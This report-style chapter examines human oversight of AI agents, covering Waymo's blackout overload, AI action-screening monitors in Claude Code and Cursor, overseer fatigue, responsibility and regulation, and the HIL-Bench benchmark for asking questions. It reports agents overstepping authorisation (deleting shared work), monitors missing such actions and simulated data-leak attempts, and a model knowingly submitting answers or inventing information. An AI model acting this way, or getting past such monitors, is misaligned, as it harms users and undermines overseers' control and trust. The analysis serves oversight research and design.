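| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 17:32 | Fire crews set out for a burning building. A Waymo car blocks one of them. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars. |
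| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of incidents to the city reach their peak. |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary congestion. The 96% figure offers limited reassurance because it counts a car that drove on after half an hour the same as one that drove on after two minutes, and the city has no access to the durations. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret.

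The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. It considers 42 an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's hotline for first responders, which people use to report blocked streets. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call.

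Reports probably peaked after the ride suspension because the cars were still on the streets. Each one had to find a place to park or cross more dark intersections on its way to a depot.

Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having problems. The suspension came 55 minutes after the surge, which supports his view. At the invented rates above, 1,650 requests would have piled up in that time. But the management and software causes can't be fully separated, because the cars' software determined when they requested confirmation, and Waymo's remedy included changing that software.

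Before Waymo explained the jams, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their connections or rejected all the advice they received. The company might also have sorted and assigned requests poorly, which can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo's account fits overload best, but lost connections may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, answering requests in order of arrival can waste time, because the first car in the queue may be unable to move until the fifth one does.

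Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. At the invented ordinary rate, the fleet sends about 125 requests every five minutes. An alert set at 200 requests in five minutes would almost never go off by chance, but at the quadrupled rate it would go off in two minutes.

The company's product director told a city hearing in March 2026 that it can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there don't have to request guidance about each traffic light (Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is probably the most valuable change, because one decision replaces thousands of requests. However, a wrong instruction for a region would affect every car in it, whereas the wrong answer about the school bus affected only one.

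Waymo told the same hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect first responders to a human within 30 seconds.

Waymo's later record is mixed. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The crowd was predictable, so the company could have kept cars away. It acted earlier when heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November, reducing its fleet before the storm and pausing service at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) still lists one car blocking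 a flooded intersection and another disabled. The response to the flood doesn't show whether Waymo's cars can now cope with dark traffic lights.

Waymo's fleet is also growing. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and will reportedly have 20,000 by the end of 2027 if the company's plans hold (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If a quarter of those 20,000 were in one city during a blackout and each sent a request for guidance every ten minutes, there would be 30,000 requests an hour, about seven times what 70 people can answer. San Francisco has asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet.

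### Approval fatigue and automatic screening

A person can also be available without checking anything. Users of the programming agent Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. The 93% alone does not prove this, because careful users would also accept 93% of prompts if 93% of the actions were fine. A steady approval rate combined with less and less time spent on each prompt would be better evidence of fatigue.

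Anthropic's alternative has a second AI model screen the actions. The agent can read files, and edit files within the project, without review. For most other actions, the reviewing model compares the command with what the user asked for. It does not see the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders only what the first flagged.

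| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data-leak attempts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

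When the screening blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The system notifies a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 ordinary actions and 20 overeager ones. The screening would wrongly block about 40 ordinary actions, stop about 17 of the overeager ones and let about three through. Asking a person about every action would produce 10,020 prompts.

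*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar system in the programming tool Cursor. Its reviewing model can also open files to see what a command would do, and it is meant to be stricter when more is at stake. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak compare this with some business customers who previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked. But the 7% counts chats and the 40% counts actions, so the comparison doesn't show how much interruptions fell. They also don't report how often the reviewer approves actions it should block. Without that, a low interruption rate is weak evidence that the system works well, because a system that approved everything would interrupt nobody.

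Whether screening improves safety depends on what it replaces. It is clearly safer than letting the agent do anything, which some users otherwise do to avoid the prompts. Anthropic's figures imply that it also stops more overeager actions than a person who would catch fewer than about 83% of them, but neither company reports how many its users catch. Anthropic warns that the system does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would include the network agent's firewall changes and rollbacks. Those produce only about five requests a week, so fatigue is a weak reason to automate their review.

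### The case that oversight wears people down

Fewer prompts leave people with more attention for each one, but supervising agents also takes skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using present-day agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them: "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research and contains no new experiment.

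Mitchell and colleagues first argue that the amount of work involved in using an agent makes it hard to stay vigilant. People are trying to get their own task done while also following the agent's plan, its tools and output that arrives faster than anyone can read. When decisions become routine, people make them quickly and by habit, and do not easily switch to careful analysis partway through a task. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who supervised programming agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became so distant from the code that they had trouble finding even simple faults.

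People who delegate a task to an agent may get fewer chances to look for evidence, question an answer or build knowledge. Experts may slowly lose skills, and newcomers may never acquire them. A company might not notice for years, because the loss matters only when the agent fails and somebody has to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired person's quick "yes" counts as a success. The agent could then learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next person check even less. They present this as a risk and have no measurements showing that it has happened.

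The evidence on vigilance is stronger than the evidence on skill. Bainbridge described the difficulty of monitoring automatic systems in 1983, and later research on automation has supported her. On skill loss from AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call that initial evidence. Reduced connectivity while using a tool does not necessarily mean that people have lost the ability to work without it, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that engineers will forget how to repair a network.

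They disagree that people will adapt to agents as easily as to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it. They partly agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that an explanation is useful only to someone who still has the attention and knowledge to use it. They also reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because that would depend on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

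### Fewer requests, better chosen

The opposing argument is that people supervise badly mainly because companies ask them to supervise too much. Suppose that 6 of the network agent's 360 monthly changes are harmful. An engineer who has to approve all 360 gets bored and catches 40% of the harmful ones, or an average of 2.4 a month. An engineer who reviews only the 20 firewall changes and rollbacks stays alert enough to catch 80% of the harmful ones among them. If those 20 include five of the six harmful changes, the engineer catches an average of four, although nobody reviews the sixth. If they include three, both arrangements catch the same number, and if they include fewer, reviewing everything catches more.

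These catch rates are invented, but they illustrate that asking less often helps only if the company knows which requests matter. The asking rule is meant to identify those requests. Anthropic's data on programmers also fits this case, since experienced users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted more often.

Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, since they describe expert attention as scarce and recommend reserving it for decisions that need human judgment. The disagreement is about how people keep up their skills. Asking for guidance less often protects people's attention, but it also removes the everyday cases they practise on. If four engineers share the network agent's eight rollbacks a month, each sees two. If the agent learns to handle six of them safely alone, each engineer sees one every two months, and it will usually be a hard one.

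Harder requests also take longer, so eliminating easy ones reduces the workload by a smaller proportion than the number of requests. Suppose half of the fleet's 1,500 hourly requests take 30 seconds and the other half take 90. Eliminating all the 30-second requests would halve the number of requests but reduce the staff needed only from 25 to 19.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy deals with a surge, inattention and loss of skill together.

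| Remedy | What it improves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Batching related requests | One decision covers many cases | Some requests have to wait, and one mistake affects the whole batch |
| Priorities | Urgent requests get answers first | The total backlog is just as large |
| Surge staff | More requests answered per hour | They take time to arrive and need training beforehand |
| A fallback state that does not block others | Waiting does less harm | A safe place to wait may not exist |
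| Rotation and breaks | Attention | More handovers and higher staffing costs |
| Practice on cases the agent could handle | Skill | Slower work and some human errors |

Batching is most useful when many agents need guidance on the same question, as with the cars at dark traffic lights. It also suits programming, where an agent can finish a unit of work and show all its changes together. It would help little with the network agent's five requests a week, which are mostly unrelated.

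Prioritizing requests matters most when demand exceeds capacity. Suppose 600 of the 6,000 requests an hour come from cars blocking an intersection or an emergency vehicle. Ten people can answer those immediately, while the other 60 work through the rest. The backlog still grows by 1,800 an hour, but it consists of requests from cars that are doing less harm.

Surge staff have to outnumber the shortfall because they must also clear the requests that build up before they arrive. If 6,000 requests an hour require 100 people and only 70 are on duty, 900 requests will be waiting after half an hour. Adding 30 people at that point would only stop the backlog from growing, while adding 45 would clear it in an hour. Surge staff also have to be qualified in advance. Waymo, for example, assigns each request only to someone certified for that kind of task.

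A good fallback state reduces the need to keep attentive and skilled people available. A car can wait 26 minutes at the side of the road without much harm, but not in an intersection. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation. A level 4 car must reach a safe condition without human help. The equivalent for the network agent is to pause work on the faulty service without freezing repairs to the others.

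Companies already use rotation and breaks, but in very different forms. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts and must leave their workstations during breaks, according to Interiano. Tesla's letter describes shifts with about 7.5 hours of active work. Shift length alone doesn't show how alert people are at the end, so a company should check whether its staff miss more in the last hours. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting known errors in an agent's output and giving anyone who misses one a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge performance instead.

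Of these remedies, only practice directly maintains skill. The network agent could pass each engineer four ordinary faults a month and hide its own diagnosis until the engineer has finished. At 15 minutes each, these would take an hour a month. The faults should be ones that can be repaired slowly without much harm, and the agent should step in if time runs out. Engineers also need to use a copy of the system to rehearse rare events, such as moving every customer to the standby site, because ordinary faults will not prepare them for those.

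## Assigning responsibility for shared decisions

A rested and well-practised engineer can still receive a request that nobody could judge properly in the time allowed. Suppose the rollback request from the earlier examples, again with 90% confidence, arrives at 02:15. It expires after ten seconds, a limit the engineer's manager set to keep interruptions short. If she doesn't reply, the agent moves customers to the read-only standby site. She approves after eight seconds, and recent customer records again become unreadable. This time she did not know about the new data format, because it was described on page four of release notes she had not read. The agent had not asked about it either.

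### Cause, blame and liability

Several people and one machine are causally responsible for this failure, meaning that they contributed to it. The records would still be readable if the developer had kept the old format, the agent had proposed something else, the manager had allowed more time or the engineer had refused. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. The developer documented the change properly, so they probably deserve none. Legal responsibility is about who must pay compensation, answer to a regulator or face punishment. The company may owe its customers compensation even if no employee deserves blame.

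The duty to do a task is also separate from liability when the task goes wrong. The engineer's duty was to review rollbacks that night, and she could have reviewed them carefully and still approved a bad one. British law on driverless cars similarly separates compensation from fault. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault, according to the UK Government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* (December 2025).

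Most accounts of responsibility agree that a person can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they had the knowledge, time and power to change it. Only some of the people involved in the rollback met this condition.

| Person | Knowledge | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Could have learned of the new format from the notes, in about three minutes | Ten seconds | Could refuse |
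| Manager who set the limit | Knew that nobody can read release notes in ten seconds | Months | Could allow more time |
| Designer of the agent | Knew that telemetry does not show changes to stored data | Months | Could make the agent check the notes or ask |

It is fair to criticize the engineer for not refusing when she had no time to check, if refusing was safe and she knew it. The standby site was available, so she had a better option than many operators do. But if her manager complains whenever customers lose full service, or if the request did not mention the standby site, she had little practical power to refuse. A person can also be responsible for their own lack of knowledge, for instance if they skipped the training on rollbacks.

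### When nobody seems to be responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that person can predict and control it. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since it was made, so its maker may be unable to predict it and its operator unable to control it. Blaming either would then be unfair, and blaming the machine makes little sense.

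One objection is that people can foresee a rate of failure without foreseeing each failure. If the network agent makes eight rollbacks a month and 90% of them work, the company should expect about ten failures a year. Whoever decided to use the agent accepted those failures and can answer for that decision. Defenders of the gap can reply that this justifies making the company pay, but doesn't identify anyone who deserves blame for a particular failure. That seems right, but a company can repair the damage and prevent the next failure without finding someone to blame.

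The failed rollback is a poor example of a responsibility gap because the designer could have predicted it. The agent had never been able to see changes to stored data. A better example would be an agent that had learned from experience to combine two harmless commands in a way that no test had covered, and so deleted a database.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, early attention went more to the operators' mistakes than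 to the systems that had confused them.

In the rollback case, the company could truthfully write "the on-call engineer approved the change" and close the investigation. That would protect the manager's time limit and the agent's design from scrutiny, and the next engineer would have the same ten seconds to decide. Retraining one person would also cost the company less than redesigning the request.

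The idea's weakness is that operators are sometimes at fault. An engineer who had five minutes and the release notes on her screen, but approved the rollback without looking at them, should still be criticized even though a machine proposed it. Fault depends on whether the operator had the knowledge, time and power to act differently, so an investigator has to establish what the operator could see and for how long.

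### Keeping control meaningful

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain them as follows:

- **Tracking:** the system, including its people, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
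- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or interacts with the system properly understands what it can do, what effects it may have and their moral importance.

They compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. The network agent responded to the error rate but not to customers' need to read their records. It would have proposed the same rollback whether or not the data had changed, so it failed the tracking condition on a very important point.

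It is less clear whether the tracing condition is met. The agent's designer understood that telemetry does not show stored data, and that may be enough, because the condition requires only one person with this understanding. A system can therefore satisfy it even if the person who approves the action understands almost nothing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly close this loophole by also requiring that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, the engineer carries a small share of the responsibility and the manager a larger one.

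Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite critics who say that meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores operating conditions and gives designers no concrete guidance. The properties they propose are an attempt to answer these criticisms, but they come from discussions among researchers, not from tests on working systems. Chiou and Lee add in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that tracking and tracing do not fully address problems that arise in the moment between a particular person and a particular machine. They want machines to anticipate what the person needs and communicate their own limits at the time, instead of leaving these to the terms of use. For the rollback, the agent would tell the engineer that it has not checked the data format. Chiou and Lee are still developing a way to measure how well a machine does this, so a company cannot yet use it as a standard.

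Meaningful human control is the most useful of the three ideas before a failure, because a designer can ask whether changing a relevant fact would change what the system does. The crumple zone is more useful afterwards, as a warning to investigators. The responsibility gap matters most when a company proposes to use an agent whose behaviour nobody can predict well enough to limit.

### Whom people blame

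The public may not distribute blame as these theories recommend. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

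The rollback resembles the case with two mistakes, since the agent made a bad proposal and the engineer failed to stop it. Colleagues who hear about it may therefore blame her too much and the agent too little. Awad and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about juries, and suggested that safety standards for such cars may have to come from legislation because jurors could underrate the machine's faults.

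People do not always blame machines less, however. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared cars driven by a machine with cars driven by a person. Participants made allowances for difficult situations but still blamed the machines more. The two results are compatible because people can blame the human when control is shared, but not when the car is fully automated. Both experiments used imagined road accidents, so they are only suggestive of how a company would assign blame when investigating its own staff.

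To limit the effect of hindsight, a company can show reviewers the engineer's request and the time limit, and ask what they would have done, before telling them that the rollback failed.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act gives duties to providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and to deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. For these, *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider to make effective human oversight possible. The people responsible for oversight must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

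- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state

*Article 26*, also from the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend the system's use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

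Competence and training correspond to knowledge, and authority corresponds to power, but neither article sets a minimum time for a decision. A ten-second limit is hard to reconcile with being able to interpret the output correctly, but a company could argue about what is "appropriate and proportionate". *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Knowing about the bias would not enable the engineer to read four pages in ten seconds.

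These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, gives these dates:

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use (Annex III), such as some systems in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
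| High-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars, aircraft and now machinery, are mostly outside these rules. The EU plans to add similar requirements to the separate laws for those products.

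Whether the network agent is high-risk depends on the harm its failure could cause. Under the amendments, software is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for purposes such as performance or convenience. An agent that runs an online shop is therefore probably not high-risk, while one that keeps emergency calls connected may well be. Adding an approval gate would not change this because, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidance states that human involvement does not affect the classification. That guidance is not binding, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

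### Britain's named company and operator

Britain assigns responsibility for driverless vehicles more directly. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a journey has no responsible person on board, a licensed operator must also oversee it, including by detecting and responding to problems. The UK Government expects operators to keep the ultimate legal responsibility for this oversight even if they pay another company to do the remote work.

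A person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge". Under *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), Part 2 of the Act, that person commits no offence because of how the car drives, with some exceptions. If the car signals them to take over, they generally become responsible for the driving once the time allowed has run out. But they remain immune if the car hands back control when even careful and competent driving could not have avoided the offence.

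This protection nearly writes the fairness condition into law, and it suggests a useful test for other systems. If no careful engineer could have discovered the changed data format in the time allowed, the request should not transfer responsibility to the engineer who received it.

An international regulation on automated lane keeping requires the car to give a driver at least ten seconds' warning before a takeover. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. The British Act sets no figure, and the government has asked for evidence on what it should be. Even if ten seconds is enough for someone in the driver's seat to look up and take the wheel, it may not be enough to assess a database change.

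The same government document proposes that remote assistance should not be safety critical and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin shows how difficult it is to keep assistance from becoming safety critical, since a single word removed the car's reason for stopping. The document also includes questions about how many vehicles one assistant should support and what training and working hours the law should require, so these points are not yet settled in Britain.

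Most of the scheme is not yet running. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The UK Government also has to finish the safety principles it will use to authorise vehicles. It published a draft of them in *Automated vehicles* (2026).

### What American companies do not disclose

In March 2026 the United States had no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers step in, and their practices differed widely. About half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas and need a local driving licence but not an American one, a policy the office found at no other company. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay.

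The office treats long delays and foreign licences as safety risks. The evidence for this is weak, because the 300-millisecond danger level the office cites comes from research on remote driving, in which a person steers. Another tenth of a second matters little when a worker takes several seconds to answer a question. Knowledge of local traffic law seems more important, but the worker who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so that case is not evidence against overseas staff.

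The companies say their vehicles can drive safely without remote help and will ignore dangerous advice. Waymo also argued that network quality matters more than distance, although it reported delays of 250 milliseconds for overseas workers and 150 for domestic ones. If the vehicle really makes the final decision, the company should be responsible for a bad one, not the remote worker whose answer the vehicle accepted.

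Their secrecy about how often workers step in is harder to defend, though the raw number could be misleading. Waymo's cars sometimes send requests for context they do not need, so a high rate would not necessarily mean poor driving. The public would learn much more from the number of requests of each type, the share of replies that were wrong and how often a vehicle rejected a reply.

California has since adopted its own rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), dated 28 April, announces licensing, permit and training standards for remote staff. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can now send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that these notices began on 1 July and that the manufacturer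 has 72 hours to respond. To obtain a permit, companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition of a remote assistant to match an industry standard after companies objected to the earlier one. The department also stopped collecting counts of "disengagements", in which a test vehicle leaves automated mode, because these included routine and precautionary cases. Companies must instead report events such as hard braking, immobilised vehicles and failures that affect driving. The department's summary of the new data does not mention how often vehicles ask for guidance, so the main gap the senator's office found may remain. The rules may not last, because a truck drivers' union has promised to sue and some state and federal politicians want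 to overturn them.

### Naming an owner and keeping a record

A company can assign responsibility well without waiting for these laws. It can start by naming one owner for each class of action in the action table, such as the release manager for rollbacks and the head of security for firewall changes. The owner answers for the rules on what the agent may do, what a request must contain and how long the approver has. The engineer on call answers only for her reply, judged by what she could see. The owner should be a person with a named deputy, because when a whole department is the owner, everyone can easily assume that somebody else is checking.

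The owner then has to give the approver a practical way to refuse. If reading the release notes takes three minutes and the service can wait, a ten-second limit is indefensible. At six failed payments a minute, waiting three more minutes would add only about 18 failures. The request should state what happens after a refusal, and a reasonable refusal should never count against the engineer, even if the rollback would have worked.

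For faults that do leave only ten seconds to respond, the owner should approve a limited response in advance, such as the move to the standby site, and be accountable for that decision.

The log should allow someone else to reconstruct the decision. An entry for the failed rollback might look like this:

| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 02:15:00: roll back release 5.2. Expires at 02:15:10. |
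| Evidence shown | Error graph and "confidence 90%". Link to the release notes, not opened. |
| Reply | On screen from 02:15:03. Approved by the on-call engineer at 02:15:08. |
| Action | 02:15:09: rollback begins, with the exact command and the versions of the agent and its model. |
| Result | 02:19: errors stop. 02:31: first report of unreadable records. |

The entry shows that the engineer had the request on her screen for five seconds, a detail that "approved by engineer" would have left out. Separate software should write the log so that neither the agent nor the people involved can alter it.

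The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short if customers can sue for longer. Britain is considering 39 months for certain data from driverless vehicles, which covers the three years an injured person has to bring a claim, plus three months to retrieve the data. At 360 changes a month, the network agent would produce about 14,000 entries in 39 months. These would take up roughly 700 megabytes at 50 kilobytes each, so storage is not a serious obstacle. The log may raise privacy problems, though, because it also records how quickly each employee responds, and the company should restrict who can see those response times.

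Finally, the company should review near misses, decisions that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the agent makes 96 rollbacks in a year and ten fail. Engineers also refuse six that would have damaged data, and approve 15 too quickly to have read the request, though all 15 work. Reviewing these 21 near misses as well as the failures would let the company learn from 31 cases instead of ten, without waiting for more damage.

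People will report near misses only if it is safe for them to do so. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to reduce future risk, without establishing blame or liability. A company can run its own reviews the same way and handle deliberate misconduct separately. Each review should end with a change assigned to the owner of that class of action and a date for making it. If the owner decides to keep the ten-second limit, the log should record that decision and the reasons for it.

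## Testing the agent and then the human-agent team

Before giving the agent more freedom, the release manager who owns rollbacks needs evidence that the agent asks when a person could help, and that the help then improves the result. It makes sense to test the agent alone first, with software playing the person who answers. A company can then run thousands of trials overnight and reject a poor agent before any engineer has spent time on it.

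### A benchmark for asking

Most benchmarks for agents supply complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores the same as one that asks about it. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, built at the data company Scale AI, that distinguishes guessing from asking. The test has 300 tasks, half of them changes to software and half questions to answer from a database. Each task contains three to five deliberate gaps, for a total of 1,131.

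| Type of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, with no definition of quick |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | List "countries in the Middle East", where people disagree about which countries belong |
| Contradiction | 22% | Report on northern California schools, followed by the names of southern ones |

An agent usually finds the gaps only by working on the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the written request for the database tasks but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A test that checks whether an agent asks for clarification of one vague sentence would not measure its ability to find gaps while working.

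The agent can question a simulated human, which is a language model with a list of the gaps and their answers. The simulated human gives the answer if a question targets a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models almost never solved without asking, so lucky guesses hardly affect the scores.

Their measure, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

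- Precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
- Recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent cannot get a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

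The success rates below count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Ask-F1 | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
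| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

When the models had to decide when to ask, their success rates fell from 67–91% to 1–39%. Part of this fall occurred because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four in a typical database task only 14% of the time. In ordinary work, resolving three of the four is often still useful. But recall was itself low, and no model exceeded 37% on the software tasks.

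### Different failures and a trained improvement

The researchers analyzed more than 3,600 failed runs and found that the models failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap in their knowledge. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a database column that did not exist according to the documentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 per task, but only 36% of its questions were relevant.

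Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, emphasises that this happened in 45% of the model's "alignment failures", in which a model pursues the wrong goal or invents information. That figure comes from only 20 runs in which the model had no way to ask for guidance. When it could ask, the share was 40% of another 20 runs, so the pattern may be real, but both samples are small.

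A company should look for such patterns in its own agent because they need different remedies. If the network agent does not detect that telemetry omits stored data, a written list of what telemetry omits might help, but making it easier for the agent to ask questions will not. If it detects the omission and rolls back anyway, an approval gate is the better remedy.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a run, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had asked about. With four gaps in a task, a question about a new one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of hitting a new gap is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. These points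 correspond to L and c in the asking rule, so a company that used them unchanged would be accepting someone else's estimate of what its engineers' time is worth.

Elfeki and colleagues report that the training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that success rates also rose. Training on only one kind of task also improved the model's asking on the other. This suggests that asking is partly a general skill, though each result comes from only 30 tasks not seen in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes a different reward, based on how much a question reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. This should discourage questions that merely sound considerate.

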